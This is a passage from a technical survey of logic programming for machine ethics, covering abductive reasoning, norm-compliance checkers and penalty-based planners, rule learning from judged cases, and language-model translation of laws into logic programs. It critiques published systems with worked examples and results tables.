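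The obvious way to solve a condition of the form "not p" is to find every solution for p and then deny them all, which can take very long. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this in TABDUAL, the part of QUALM that performs abduction, by generating rules for how each statement can fail, as s(CASP) does. To explain why the library is open, the computer has to show that both rules that would close it fail. The first fails only if it is not the weekend. The second fails only if it is the weekend, which contradicts the first assumption, or if the librarians are not absent, which requires that there is no strike. The only solution is therefore that it is not the weekend and there is no strike.

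TABDUAL treats integrity constraints in the same way, with "false" as the statement to defeat. Checking a constraint can rule out a solution or add assumptions to it. Suppose librarians are also absent during renovations, but the city allows renovations only at weekends. On a weekday, the computer can defeat "false" only by assuming that there is no renovation. This contradicts the explanation that the library is closed for renovation, so the computer drops that explanation. If the explanation is a strike, the computer keeps it and adds the assumption that there is no renovation.

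### Using an ASP solver

A programmer can also translate an abductive problem into answer set programming. The pair of rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two stable models, and a similar pair makes any assumption optional:

```
alert if not no_alert.
no_alert if not alert.
```

Four such pairs, one for each of the robot's possible assumptions, produce 16 stable models. The goals then become constraints that remove the unsuitable ones:

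```
false if not no_answer.
false if danger and not alert and not unanswered_danger.
```

Ten models remain, because the solver also keeps sets with unnecessary assumptions, such as {asleep, alert}. Weak constraints can then rank the models by their breaches.

The translation lets the programmer use fast, well-tested solvers, but replacing every variable with all its values can take a lot of time and memory. In a hospital with a total of 30 people and objects to consider, a rule with four variables becomes 810,000 rules. Most solvers also process rules that are irrelevant to the patient and that a backward search never reaches.

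### Looking for the best solution

Both methods can find a solution that satisfies the goals, but a normative framework requires a best one. The usual technique is branch and bound, in which the computer drops any branch that is already worse than its best solution so far, as in the map-colouring example. Suppose the robot knows that its patient has collapsed, and the penalty is 1 for a privacy breach and 10 for an unanswered danger. After finding the solution with the alert, which has a penalty of 1, the computer can abandon any branch, even an incomplete one, as soon as its total penalty exceeds 1.

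Gavanelli and colleagues add this technique to SCIFF and show that "best" needs a careful definition. They compare costs across all sets of assumptions that satisfy the constraints. Suppose an agent can take a route that costs 1 or a route that costs 2. If the agent looked for the lowest cost within only one set, a plan that assumes only the second route would count as optimal, because its set contains no lower cost.

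Their version also allows one optimisation inside another. In their example, player A moves first and wants a high score, and player B moves second and wants a low one:

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A plays 1 | 4 | 3 |

If A plays 0, the computer first finds a reply for B that scores 5. It rejects B's other reply, which scores 10, because that is worse for B. A can therefore count on 5, so any other move has to guarantee at least 5. The computer rejects playing 1 because it guarantees only 3.

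Each optimisation has to specify which assumptions it may make, so that A can't choose B's move. A designer could apply the worst-case rule to the care robot with an inner optimisation that finds the worst explanation for each action and an outer one that selects the action.

Gavanelli and colleagues prove that the answers their procedure returns are correct under their definition, but they do not measure its speed. They cite van Nuffelen and Denecker's earlier comparison of programming effort. For one problem, a conventional constraint program took 400 lines and some weeks of work, while the abductive version took 11 formulas, which its programmers wrote after a few hours of discussion.

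### The worst case

For a program without variables or negation, a computer can check one set of assumptions quickly, because it only has to build the minimal model and test the goals in it. The search is difficult because there are so many sets to check. Such problems belong to the class NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

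Abduction is also among the hardest problems in NP. This follows from satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false statements that meet a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A satisfiability problem becomes an abduction problem if the program is empty, every statement is a possible assumption and every condition is a goal. The abductive solutions are then exactly the ways to meet the conditions. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast general method for abduction would solve every problem in NP quickly, and nobody has found one. The same holds under the well-founded semantics, because a computer can build the well-founded model in polynomial time too.

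Other versions of the task are harder still, as far as anyone knows. If the goal must be true in every stable model, the computer has to find a suitable set of assumptions and also rule out a stable model in which the goal fails. This places the problem one level above NP. Gavanelli and colleagues note that games, in which each player has to consider the other's replies, are typically in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

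Proving that a solution is best is hard in a different way. If we add "or sanction" to every condition in the satisfiability problem, assuming the sanction meets all the conditions at once, but it is a best solution only if the original conditions cannot all be met. Someone who thinks a breach was avoidable can prove it with one compliant alternative, which anybody can check quickly. But no known method of proof always gives a short proof that no alternative existed. A machine that had to break a norm may therefore be unable to show this before its deadline, or even long afterwards.

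These results describe the worst case. A computer that tried every set of assumptions, at a million sets a second, would need about one second for 20 possible assumptions, 13 days for 40 and 36,000 years for 60. In practice, constraints often rule out most branches early, but testing a robot on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee that its next search will finish in time.

Branch and bound helps because the agent can stop at any time and use the best solution found so far. Sanction atoms help too, because the agent can satisfy all its breakable duties immediately by assuming every sanction. It therefore has a solution from the start, unless an unbreakable constraint rules that solution out. For the care robot, however, that solution could leave its patient on the floor, so its designer should choose the fallback deliberately, for example by having the robot alert the staff whenever the search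 runs out of time.

### Reusing partial solutions

An agent often has to solve the same subproblem many times. Tabling saves work by storing the solutions. Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate it with an aeroplane in a storm:

```
storm if cumulonimbus.
hit_by_lightning if storm and low_altitude.
crash if hit_by_lightning and storm.
```

The possible assumptions are that the plane has entered a cumulonimbus, a towering thundercloud, and that it is flying low. Suppose somebody asks for explanations of the storm, the lightning strike and the crash, in that order:

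| Query | What TABDUAL does | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| storm | works it out and stores it | {cumulonimbus} |
| hit_by_lightning | assumes low altitude, then adds the stored solution for the storm | {cumulonimbus, low_altitude} |
| crash | takes the stored solution for the strike, which already includes the one for the storm | {cumulonimbus, low_altitude} |

Ordinary tabling stores answers that hold in any context. An abductive solution has to fit the assumptions the computer has already made, which differ from one query to the next. TABDUAL therefore stores the solution for the storm without those assumptions and merges it with the current ones each time. If the current assumptions include "no cumulonimbus", the merge fails and the computer tries another stored solution.

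The saving here is trivial, but tabling could save more when a system has to explain a decision. To find out what would have changed the decision, the system may have to repeat it hundreds of times, and most of the subproblems stay the same. Tabling doesn't remove the worst case, though. A statement with 20 conditions, each with two independent explanations, has over a million solutions to store.

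### Legal and ethical checkers outside the planner

Pereira and Saptawijaya's system and SCIFF perform abduction in the strict sense. Three recent projects that tested agents under norms use related methods. RECOMP and a comparison of "moral rebel" agents use hierarchical task networks (HTNs), in which a planner splits a task into smaller tasks until only actions remain. The third, on penalties, uses ASP planning. The three projects' running times are therefore weak evidence about abductive procedures, although all these systems must search a growing number of options.

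RECOMP is a French, German and Japanese project on checking an AI system's compliance with norms while it acts. According to *Research on Real Time Compliance Mechanism for AI*, a summary on the website of the French research agency ANR, the 36-month project started in March 2021 with 251,200 euros from the agency. RECOMP treats legal norms as hard constraints and ethical norms as soft ones.

*Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a company that moves a user's personal data between servers to recommend jobs. The planner has two options each for the dataset, the outward route, the recommendation process and the return route, which gives 16 plans. A legal checker tests every action against parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and rejects a plan if any action in it is illegal. The user has not authorised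 one of the datasets for recommendations, so eight plans remain.

An ethical checker then ranks these plans by six norms, which concern the amount of data, its sensitivity, transfers outside the EU, server safety, efficiency and bias. It compares every pair of plans by a vote across the norms and chooses the plan with the best record in these comparisons. The chosen plan keeps the data inside the EU in both directions and uses the less biased process, although its route is the busiest.

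This result depends on how the designers divided up the norms. The norm on transfers outside the EU and the norm on server safety rank all eight plans identically, so their shared ranking beats the efficiency ranking two to one. If the designers had merged these two norms into one, the four plans with the less biased process, including one that sends the data outside the EU both ways, would have tied for first.

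The planner also responds to changes. If the EU server on the return route fails after the data has been processed, the planner finds a route through the server outside the EU and submits it to both checkers.

### Three ways to connect the planner and the checkers

The planner and the checkers are separate programs, because experts in different fields and countries have to maintain them. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025), compare three ways for them to exchange information:

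- In default mode, the planner keeps all the facts. The checkers query it whenever they need one, and it calls them after every action.
- In all-subscription mode, each checker has its own copy of every fact that can change, and the planner keeps the copies up to date.
- In subscription mode, each checker receives only the facts that its norms depend on. The planner skips the checks after a successful action that changes none of those facts.

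The test uses a network of seven servers and 16 items of personal data from two users. Some users do not allow certain items to leave the EU. The ethical checker ranks six criteria strictly, with technical safety first. In eight scenarios, Hayashi and colleagues measured the computing time in seconds and the number of interactions between the programs:

| Change while the plan runs | Time, default | Time, subscription | Interactions, default | Interactions, all-subscription | Interactions, subscription |
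|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.5 | 16,916 | 84 | 25 |
| A server fails | 2.4 | 1.3 | 46,038 | 121 | 35 |
| A server fails and recovers | 2.8 | 1.6 | 50,357 | 140 | 51 |
| A quiet server becomes busy and a busy one quiet | 2.3 | 1.2 | 24,617 | 104 | 35 |
| A server becomes unsafe | 2.7 | 1.3 | 32,760 | 121 | 43 |
| A user withdraws one permission | 3.4 | 0.8 | 41,069 | 157 | 47 |
| A user withdraws two permissions, one after the other | 86.0 | 49.7 | 92,655 | 337 | 73 |
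| A user withdraws a permission and a server becomes unsafe | 19.4 | 11.0 | 60,612 | 216 | 107 |

All-subscription mode took about as long as default mode. Subscription mode took an average of 48% of the default time per scenario, but its total time was 56% of the default total because the slowest scenarios sped up less than most of the others.

The reduction in interactions probably matters more. Hayashi and colleagues ran all the programs on one laptop, so their times include almost no communication. If the programs were on different servers and each interaction took a hundredth of a second, communication would add 15 minutes to the scenario with two withdrawn permissions in default mode, but less than a second in subscription mode.

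Subscription mode depends on a correct list of relevant facts. If a legislature adds a condition to the law and nobody adds the corresponding fact to the checker's list, the planner may skip a check that it now needs.

Even in the fastest mode, the scenario with two withdrawn permissions took 50 seconds to compute, which is acceptable for a data transfer but too long for a vehicle in traffic. Part of the delay may be because the planner has to complete a plan before the legal checker can reject it, whereas an abductive search drops a branch as soon as it violates a constraint. Hayashi and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to call the checkers during planning so that the results can guide the planner.

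The division also affects the quality of the chosen plan. The planner generates at most 16 plans, starting with those of lowest cost, so the most ethical plan may never reach the ethical checker. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose selecting plans by other criteria as well as cost. ANR's summary also proposes checking ethical norms along several possible sequences in advance, called speculative computation, but the 2025 comparison does not test this.

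### Penalties for breaking a policy

In RECOMP, the agent can never break a legal norm. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, consider agents that may have to break one, for example during a rescue. They extend AOPL, a language for writing permissions and obligations, so that each rule can carry a penalty. A translator turns the rules into ASP, and a solver looks for the best plan. For every breach, the answer set lists the rule, the penalty and the time step. These entries serve the same purpose as sanction atoms, with the time step added.

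The main example is a self-driving car in a town with 14 locations and 11 policy rules. Penalties run from 1 to 3 points, a scale that Tummala and Inclezan chose for illustration. In an emergency the solver minimises travel time first and penalties second, and otherwise it does the reverse. For one journey it finds these plans:

| Mode | Route | Time units | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | enters a "Do not enter" street and speeds on all four stretches | 30 | 15 |
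| Non-emergency | takes a longer route and waits for a school bus | 67 | 0 |

In an emergency, the car ranks time strictly above penalty points, so no penalty, however large, could make it choose a slower plan. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint against breaches that could harm people, and also give such breaches a much higher penalty, such as 50 points. If every option might harm somebody, as in the trolley cases, a designer can replace the hard constraint with a soft one at the highest priority level.

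The protection covers only the rules that the designer has marked. In one emergency, people are crossing the road ahead. Under an earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan, which considered only the number of steps, the vehicle drives on without stopping. Under the new one, it stops, but it approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. This plan is optimal for the numbers the solver was given, but those numbers do not reflect the danger. The rule about stopping for pedestrians has the high penalty, and the rule about speeding does not. The speeding penalty also stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, and all speeds above 55 mph count as equally fast, so slowing from 85 mph to 65 would not reduce the penalty.

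Tummala and Inclezan tested the framework on 14 scenarios in a nine-room building and 13 scenarios in the town. The building scenarios took less than half a second each, compared with two to four seconds for the earlier framework. In the town, the new framework was slower because it also chooses a speed for each stretch of road. It took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds with six possible speeds and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds with eleven. The earlier framework took less than two seconds but chose poorer speeds, such as 5 mph on a 25 mph road.

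Planning took much longer when the agent had a few more speeds to choose from. Across the same ten scenarios, the average planning time in non-emergency mode was 4.2 seconds with six speeds, 5.1 with seven and 9.0 with eight. A later version saves time by ignoring rules about actions that are physically impossible at a given moment. It took about three seconds with six speeds and five or six seconds with eleven. A car at 45 mph travels about 60 metres in three seconds, so the method might suit choosing a route before departure but not reacting to a pedestrian.

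The framework also assumes that the policy is unambiguous. It does not cover cases where one rule permits an action, another forbids it, and neither has priority. Penalties help an agent decide whether to break a rule to reach its goal, but Sartre's young man would have to rank his duties before the framework could apply to his case.

### Rebels in a search-and-rescue task

An agent may also have a moral reason to depart from its orders. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents whose user has assigned them one victim to rescue. On the way, an agent may find other victims, and may have to choose between a short route through hazardous cells, which violates a norm, and a longer route around them.

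All five agents use the same HTN planner but differ in the rules that let them change their task list while they act. The utilitarian agent goes to a nearby victim if picking that person up would raise a score. The score gives 100 points for each rescued victim and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts points for deaths, hazards and time. The deontic agent replaces a step into a hazard with a safer one where it can. The utilitarian-deontic agent combines these rules. The dutiful agent also checks that it can still reach its assigned victim in time before it helps anyone else.

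Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map had 20 by 20 cells, five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. Victims had to be picked up within 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two. In one condition, entering a hazardous cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still violated the norm. The second condition gave these results:

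| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100.0% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims per map on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither entered a hazard. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a part of moral behaviour separate from counting consequences and obeying norms. The figures support this, although the agents also differ in how many extra rescues they may make. The dutiful agent is limited to one per mission, and the other has no limit.

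The amoral agent's perfect score follows from the size of the map. No cell is more than 38 steps from any other, and victims survive for 45 steps, so an agent that goes straight to its victim always arrives in time. The deontic and dutiful agents could have done the same, but they failed to rescue almost one assigned victim in five. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the map, so many of those victims were probably inside a zone that the agents refused to enter. A human rescuer might well think that saving a life justifies entering a hazard, particularly one that does not slow the rescuer down. An agent could enter the zone and record the violation if a sanction atom replaced the absolute ban.

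The comparison is also unfair to utilitarianism. The utilitarian agent compares its present score with its score just after picking up another victim. It gains 50 points for the pickup and usually loses only a few for the journey, so it nearly always makes the detour. If the assigned victim later dies because of the detour, the agent's comparison leaves that death out. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would include it, so the result counts against a short-sighted rule, not against judging actions by their consequences.

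When hazards took extra time, the deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of cases and the amoral agent in 72.6%. The amoral agent did better once hazards no longer took extra time, which shows that the deontic agent's advantage came from avoiding delays. A small simulation suits this kind of test because researchers can change one feature of the world and keep everything else the same.

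It is much less informative about how often an agent would succeed elsewhere. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, but these cover only random variation among maps of one kind. With a deadline of 30 steps instead of 45, even the amoral agent would sometimes arrive too late. The rescue task has one norm and the town has 11 rules, so neither shows how the methods would handle hundreds of provisions and their exceptions. The designers also marked the dangerous cells in advance, so these agents don't have to decide what counts as a hazard.

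## Getting norms into the program

Researchers wrote the norms for the rescue agents and the self-driving car by hand. A common objection to logic programs for norms is that somebody always has to do this. Hospitals and legislatures write their norms in ordinary language, and a rule in a program can misstate what they meant. There are three ways to get from the text to the program: experts can encode the norms, a learning algorithm can infer rules from cases that people have judged, or a language model can translate the text.

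### From a principle to a testable rule

A principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" contains nothing that a program can test. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process for turning principles into rules. Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help after a fall. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users work through three steps:

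1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm.
2. For each principle they find a proxy, which is something concrete that can stand in for it. The proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition.
3. They write rules that connect events the robot can detect to actions it can perform, and add exceptions with "unless".

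Two of the resulting rules, with simplified names, are:

```
R2: when smoke_alarm then call_support within 2 minutes
R3: when human_on_floor then call_support within 4 minutes
    unless (not human_assents)
    then not call_support within 4 minutes
```

The four-minute figure isn't in any principle, so the group had to choose it. If a rule depends on something the robot can't detect, the group has to add a sensor or drop the function. Calinescu and colleagues accept that some projects should end at this point.

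The two rules can conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. R2 requires a call within the next two minutes, but R3 forbids one for the next three. Software that compares rules in pairs can find this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban in R3 to one minute. This resolves the conflict but protects the user's autonomy less, because after one minute no rule stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes. An exception for smoke would have kept the longer ban for all other falls.

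### Three checks on one exception

There are three different things to check in an encoded norm. The rule must parse, which means that the computer can read it. The rules must be consistent, so that they never make incompatible demands. And each rule must say what the norm means. R3 passes the first two checks once the ban is shorter, but it fails the third. The norm behind it is roughly "call for help when someone is on the floor, unless they refuse". As a logic program, R3 would be:

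```
call if on_floor and not exception.
exception if not assents.
```

This parses. It is also consistent, since it has exactly one stable model whatever facts we add about the fall and the assent. But it gives the wrong result in one case:

| Person on the floor | What the norm requires | What the program derives |
|---|---|---|
| agrees to a call | call | call |
| refuses a call | no call | no call |
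| does not answer | call | no call |

Because "not assents" is negation as failure, silence has the same effect as a refusal. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot leaves them on the floor. The care robot in the earlier example had the opposite fault, because it took any answer as proof that the patient was safe.

Calinescu and colleagues report that a tool called LEGOS can find this mistake by checking the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. One of these is calling for help for an unresponsive person, and LEGOS shows that the robot cannot do this under any sequence of events. The third check can therefore be partly automated, but only if somebody has already thought of the unconscious person and added that case to the list.

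The published repair makes the exception apply only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to detect responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. Another repair would replace "not assents" with "refuses". If the user only mumbles in reply, the published repair forbids the call for a minute, because the user is responsive and has not assented. The alternative requires the call, because the user has not refused. Both versions parse and are consistent, so only a person who knows the norm's purpose can choose between them.

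### Who decides what the words cover

Few people both understand the law and can program. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, review eFLINT, a language for specifying norms, which developers have built into 11 software systems. They distinguish three activities. Interpretation turns a legal text into explicit norms. Qualification establishes whether the facts of a case fall under the terms of those norms, such as whether the son's stay in the rented room counts as a sublease. Assessment determines whether someone complied. The software automates only assessment. Interpretation and qualification are subjective, and people may dispute them in court.

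Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that eFLINT suits software experts rather than lawyers, who are meant to use a related language, FLINT, and fill in a form for each type of action. The form for conducting a marriage, for example, names the couple and the priest who acts, and records that the action ends an attempt to marry and creates a valid marriage. A programmer then writes the eFLINT version, which can run on the ASP solver Clingo. This division lets each expert work in a familiar format, but the lawyer who approved the form can't easily check the code.

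The language also separates permission from power, which is the ability to change someone's legal position. A priest might conduct a marriage against his bishop's orders, and the couple could still be married. A program that contained only the prohibition would miss the marriage's validity. In Kowalski and Satoh's framework, the programmer could put the legal effect in a rule, "valid_marriage if ceremony", and the prohibition in a goal with its own sanction atom, so that the model would contain both the marriage and the breach.

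### Open-textured words

Some words have no exact boundary, and legal theorists call them open-textured. "Reasonable" is the usual example. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, met this problem when they encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming. Taking an object by snatching it is one crime, and using violence against the person who holds it turns the crime into robbery:

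```
snatch_theft(R, V) if theft(R, V, C)
    and violence_to_object(R, C)
    and not violence_to_person(R, V).
```

The distinction depends partly on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body, which can't be measured objectively. Dovier and colleagues therefore let the solver choose among several levels of attachment, which gives one answer set for each. If evidence such as a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, a constraint removes the levels inconsistent with it. If every remaining answer set contains the same verdict, the vagueness doesn't matter. Otherwise, the judge can see which level leads to which verdict.

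A machine that has to act must choose one reading of a norm, and an abductive program may choose it for the wrong reason. Suppose the care robot must alert the staff within a "reasonable" time after a patient falls silent, which could mean two, five or ten minutes. If these readings are abducibles, a robot that alerts the staff after nine minutes will assume that ten minutes is reasonable, because only that reading avoids a breach. The robot is again making a convenient assumption, this time about the meaning of a word instead of the state of the patient.

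The designer could fix one reading in advance, or require the robot to comply under every reading, which here means raising the alert within two minutes. But the strictest readings of two norms may be incompatible. If the robot must also wait a reasonable time before disturbing a silent patient, and the strictest reading of that is ten minutes, it can't satisfy both norms. The designer could also leave "reasonable" as a fact for a person to supply, which is faithful to the norm but useless when no one is available, such as at three in the morning.

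### Learning rules from judged cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule. Inductive logic programming (ILP) takes advantage of this by looking for missing rules, whereas abduction looks for missing facts. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) defines ILP as a search that starts from background knowledge B and a set of positive and negative examples. The learner looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

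An invented example shows how it works. A nurse judges whether the care robot was right to alert the staff on three occasions:

| Case | Patient silent? | Night? | In bed, according to the sensor? | Was an alert right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

A rule for "alert" can require each of the three features, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 27 candidate rules. Only four of them fit cases 1 and 2, and all four require silence. A learner that prefers short rules picks the shortest:

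```
alert if silent.
```

In case 3 this rule calls for an alert that the nurse judged wrong, so the learner has to add an exception:

```
alert if silent and not in_bed.
```

A longer rule that allows alerts only at night also fits all three cases. None of the judged cases is from the daytime, so the learner's preference for short rules determines what the robot does by day. The result also depends on the recorded features. Without the bed sensor, cases 1 and 3 would look identical but have opposite verdicts, and no rule could fit both. If case 3 had also been the only one with a visitor in the room, "not visitor" would have been just as good an exception as "not in_bed".

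MedEthEx (2005), by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, was an early use of ILP in ethics and gave advice on medical dilemmas. According to Dyoub and colleagues, it used cases in which duties conflicted to learn when one action "supersedes" another. Two later systems used the same idea. EthEl reminded patients to take their medicine, and GenEth learned principles for other kinds of autonomous system.

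Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, applied ILP to a customer service chatbot. A company's code of conduct may require honesty without specifying which sentences are dishonest, so a trainer judges sample answers and the program learns the detailed rules from those judgments. In the first case, the chatbot advertises a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer marks this as unethical, and from this case alone the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. After a second case, in which the trainer accepts an answer with supporting evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence.

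In the fourth case, the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions but spreads no false belief, and the learner produces a rule against false beliefs that doesn't mention emotions. Yet Dyoub and colleagues also consider it unethical to manipulate customers by deliberately making them afraid or sad. The feature "exploits emotions" covers both this manipulation and ordinary emotional appeals, so the learned rules can't distinguish between them. After the fourth case, the rules would allow an answer that terrified customers with well-supported facts. Dyoub and colleagues tried the learner only on a small set of invented examples, which illustrates the method but doesn't measure its accuracy.

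*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a monitor that starts with a company's code of ethics and learns a new rule when no existing one covers a case. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) extends the approach to logical agents in general, using rules that designers write, that the system learns, or both.

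Dovier and colleagues encode the articles of the Criminal Code by hand, because these have to be exact, and use a learner called ILASP to infer from past verdicts how judges have applied them. In Italy, earlier judgments are only suggestions and don't become part of the code. Every learned rule therefore carries a marker, so the user can see whether an outcome rests on the code alone or also on earlier judgments. ILASP accepts a rule if each past verdict appears in at least one answer set. Other answer sets may contain the opposite verdict, so a rule can fit every past case without determining the verdict in a new one.

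### Translation by language models

Encoding by experts is slow, and learning requires judged cases. A language model needs only the text, and it usually produces code that a computer can read. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python classes, almost all of which compiled. Capturing the meaning of the text is harder. When Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode "tight adherence" to a victim's body, it defined the term by whether the thief had gained control of the object. The code parses but is wrong, because tight adherence describes the position of an object such as a handbag, while control bears on whether the theft was completed.

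Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how often a translation into Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, is right. They took 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line on roads and kept the courts' vague wording. GPT-4.1 received a list of 60 existing predicates and translated each rule in three ways. In two of them, the model saw 19 worked examples, with the rules either in ordinary English or in a controlled English that makes their structure explicit. In the new method, the model saw no examples. It had to identify who does what under which conditions, describe the traffic scene including anything the rule leaves unsaid, and only then write the code and explain it. A translation had to be valid, correct in meaning and complete:

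| Method | Correct rules out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages, no examples | 15 |
| Ordinary English, 19 examples | 12 |
| Controlled English, 19 examples | 11 |

A lead of three rules is small, and even the best method got a quarter of the rules wrong. One of the paper's own illustrations is also questionable. The norm says that a driver must not use the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line. In simplified form, the translation is:

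```
prohibited(overtake(Driver, Vehicle))
    if driving_on(Driver, Lane1) and driving_on(Vehicle, Lane1)
    and oncoming_lane(Lane2, Lane1)
    and solid_line_between(Lane1, Lane2)
    and overtakes_using(Driver, Vehicle, Lane2).
```

This rule applies only when both vehicles are in the same lane. It forbids the driver to pull out, but a second later the driver could be in the oncoming lane, and if the program checks the facts again then, the prohibition no longer follows. The rule parses and contradicts nothing, so only somebody who imagines the manoeuvre would notice the problem.

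Whole statutes are harder to translate than single rules. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate both the tax rules and the facts of each case into Prolog, without giving them correct translations as examples. The smaller models solved at most a handful of cases. The larger ones all solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better with this approach than with any other in the study. More capable models have since replaced o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so error rates may now be lower.

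*DeonticBench* (2026) is larger, with 5,990 tasks on tax, airline and housing rules. A generated program passes only if it runs and gives the known answer to its question, and a model whose program fails gets one more attempt with the error message. This is stricter than checking whether the code parses, but each question tests only the rules used to answer it, so a program with the faulty exception for people on the floor would pass any question about someone who answers.

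### Choosing a logic for the translation

The target language also affects the result. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* compares four logics on 103 short arguments, 47 of them from bioethics. Each consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. GPT-4o or DeepSeek translates the argument, and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model sees the step that failed and revises the explanation, up to three times. The results for GPT-4o were:

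| Logic | Proof found, all cases | Proof found, bioethics | Proof found, common sense | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in obligations | 39.8% | 12.8% | 80% | 2.9% |
| KD, which is standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 76.6% | 50% | 1.9% |
| DDLE, which ranks worlds from best to worst | 51.5% | 38.3% | 60% | 12.6% |
| DDL_CJ, which separates ideal duties from duties after a breach | 74.8% | 83.0% | 50% | 5.8% |

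DeepSeek also did best with KD, at 76.7%. The advantage of first-order logic in common sense rests on only ten cases, but the gap in bioethics is too large to dismiss. First-order logic has no built-in rules for obligation, so the model has to supply them, even one as simple as "you must" implies "you may". A project that translates norms should therefore not choose first-order logic just because it is familiar.

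A proof is not evidence that the translation is faithful, however. KD cannot express that a fact is a reason for an action, so in one example the model turned "the patient's refusal is a reason not to treat" into a single symbol without internal structure. Any link between that symbol and a duty then had to come from sentences that the model added. The revisions make a proof a worse test of meaning, since a model can succeed by changing the explanation until the prover accepts it.

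### Dilemmas that a solver has checked

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, use a solver to filter a language model's translations. A model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each, it wrote a formula P for the situation and formulas D₁ and D₂ for two duties. The solver, Z3, kept a dilemma only if

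1. P and D₁ can be true together,
2. P and D₂ can be true together, and
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

The dilemma of Sartre's young man passes if P is "he can't both join and stay", D₁ is "join" and D₂ is "stay". Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. In a separate batch of 130 invented dilemmas, 101 passed. Checking consistency caught 28 of the 29 failures. In 20 of these the agent could fulfil both duties, and in eight one of the duties was impossible by itself. The remaining dilemma failed because the solver couldn't read it.

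The solver still checks only the formulas. If a novel mentions a neighbour who could take the mother in, and the model omits the neighbour from the formulas, the young man's dilemma passes the check although he could fulfil both duties. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers the encoding and not the story. They also treat every duty as a hard constraint, so the formulas can't express that one duty outweighs the other. They suggest weighted soft constraints as a remedy.

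They then used the 156 dilemmas to train a small language model, Gemma-4 4B. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, compared its own arguments in pairs, and received a reward for the better ones. Tests on other material gave mixed results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the order of the options changes | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
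| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier but no better at moral judgement. This result is weak evidence about the filter's value, because every version was trained on dilemmas that had passed the filter, and the reward depended on the model's own assessment of its arguments. The solver guaranteed that each dilemma contained a conflict between formulas, but it was not used to decide how to resolve that conflict.

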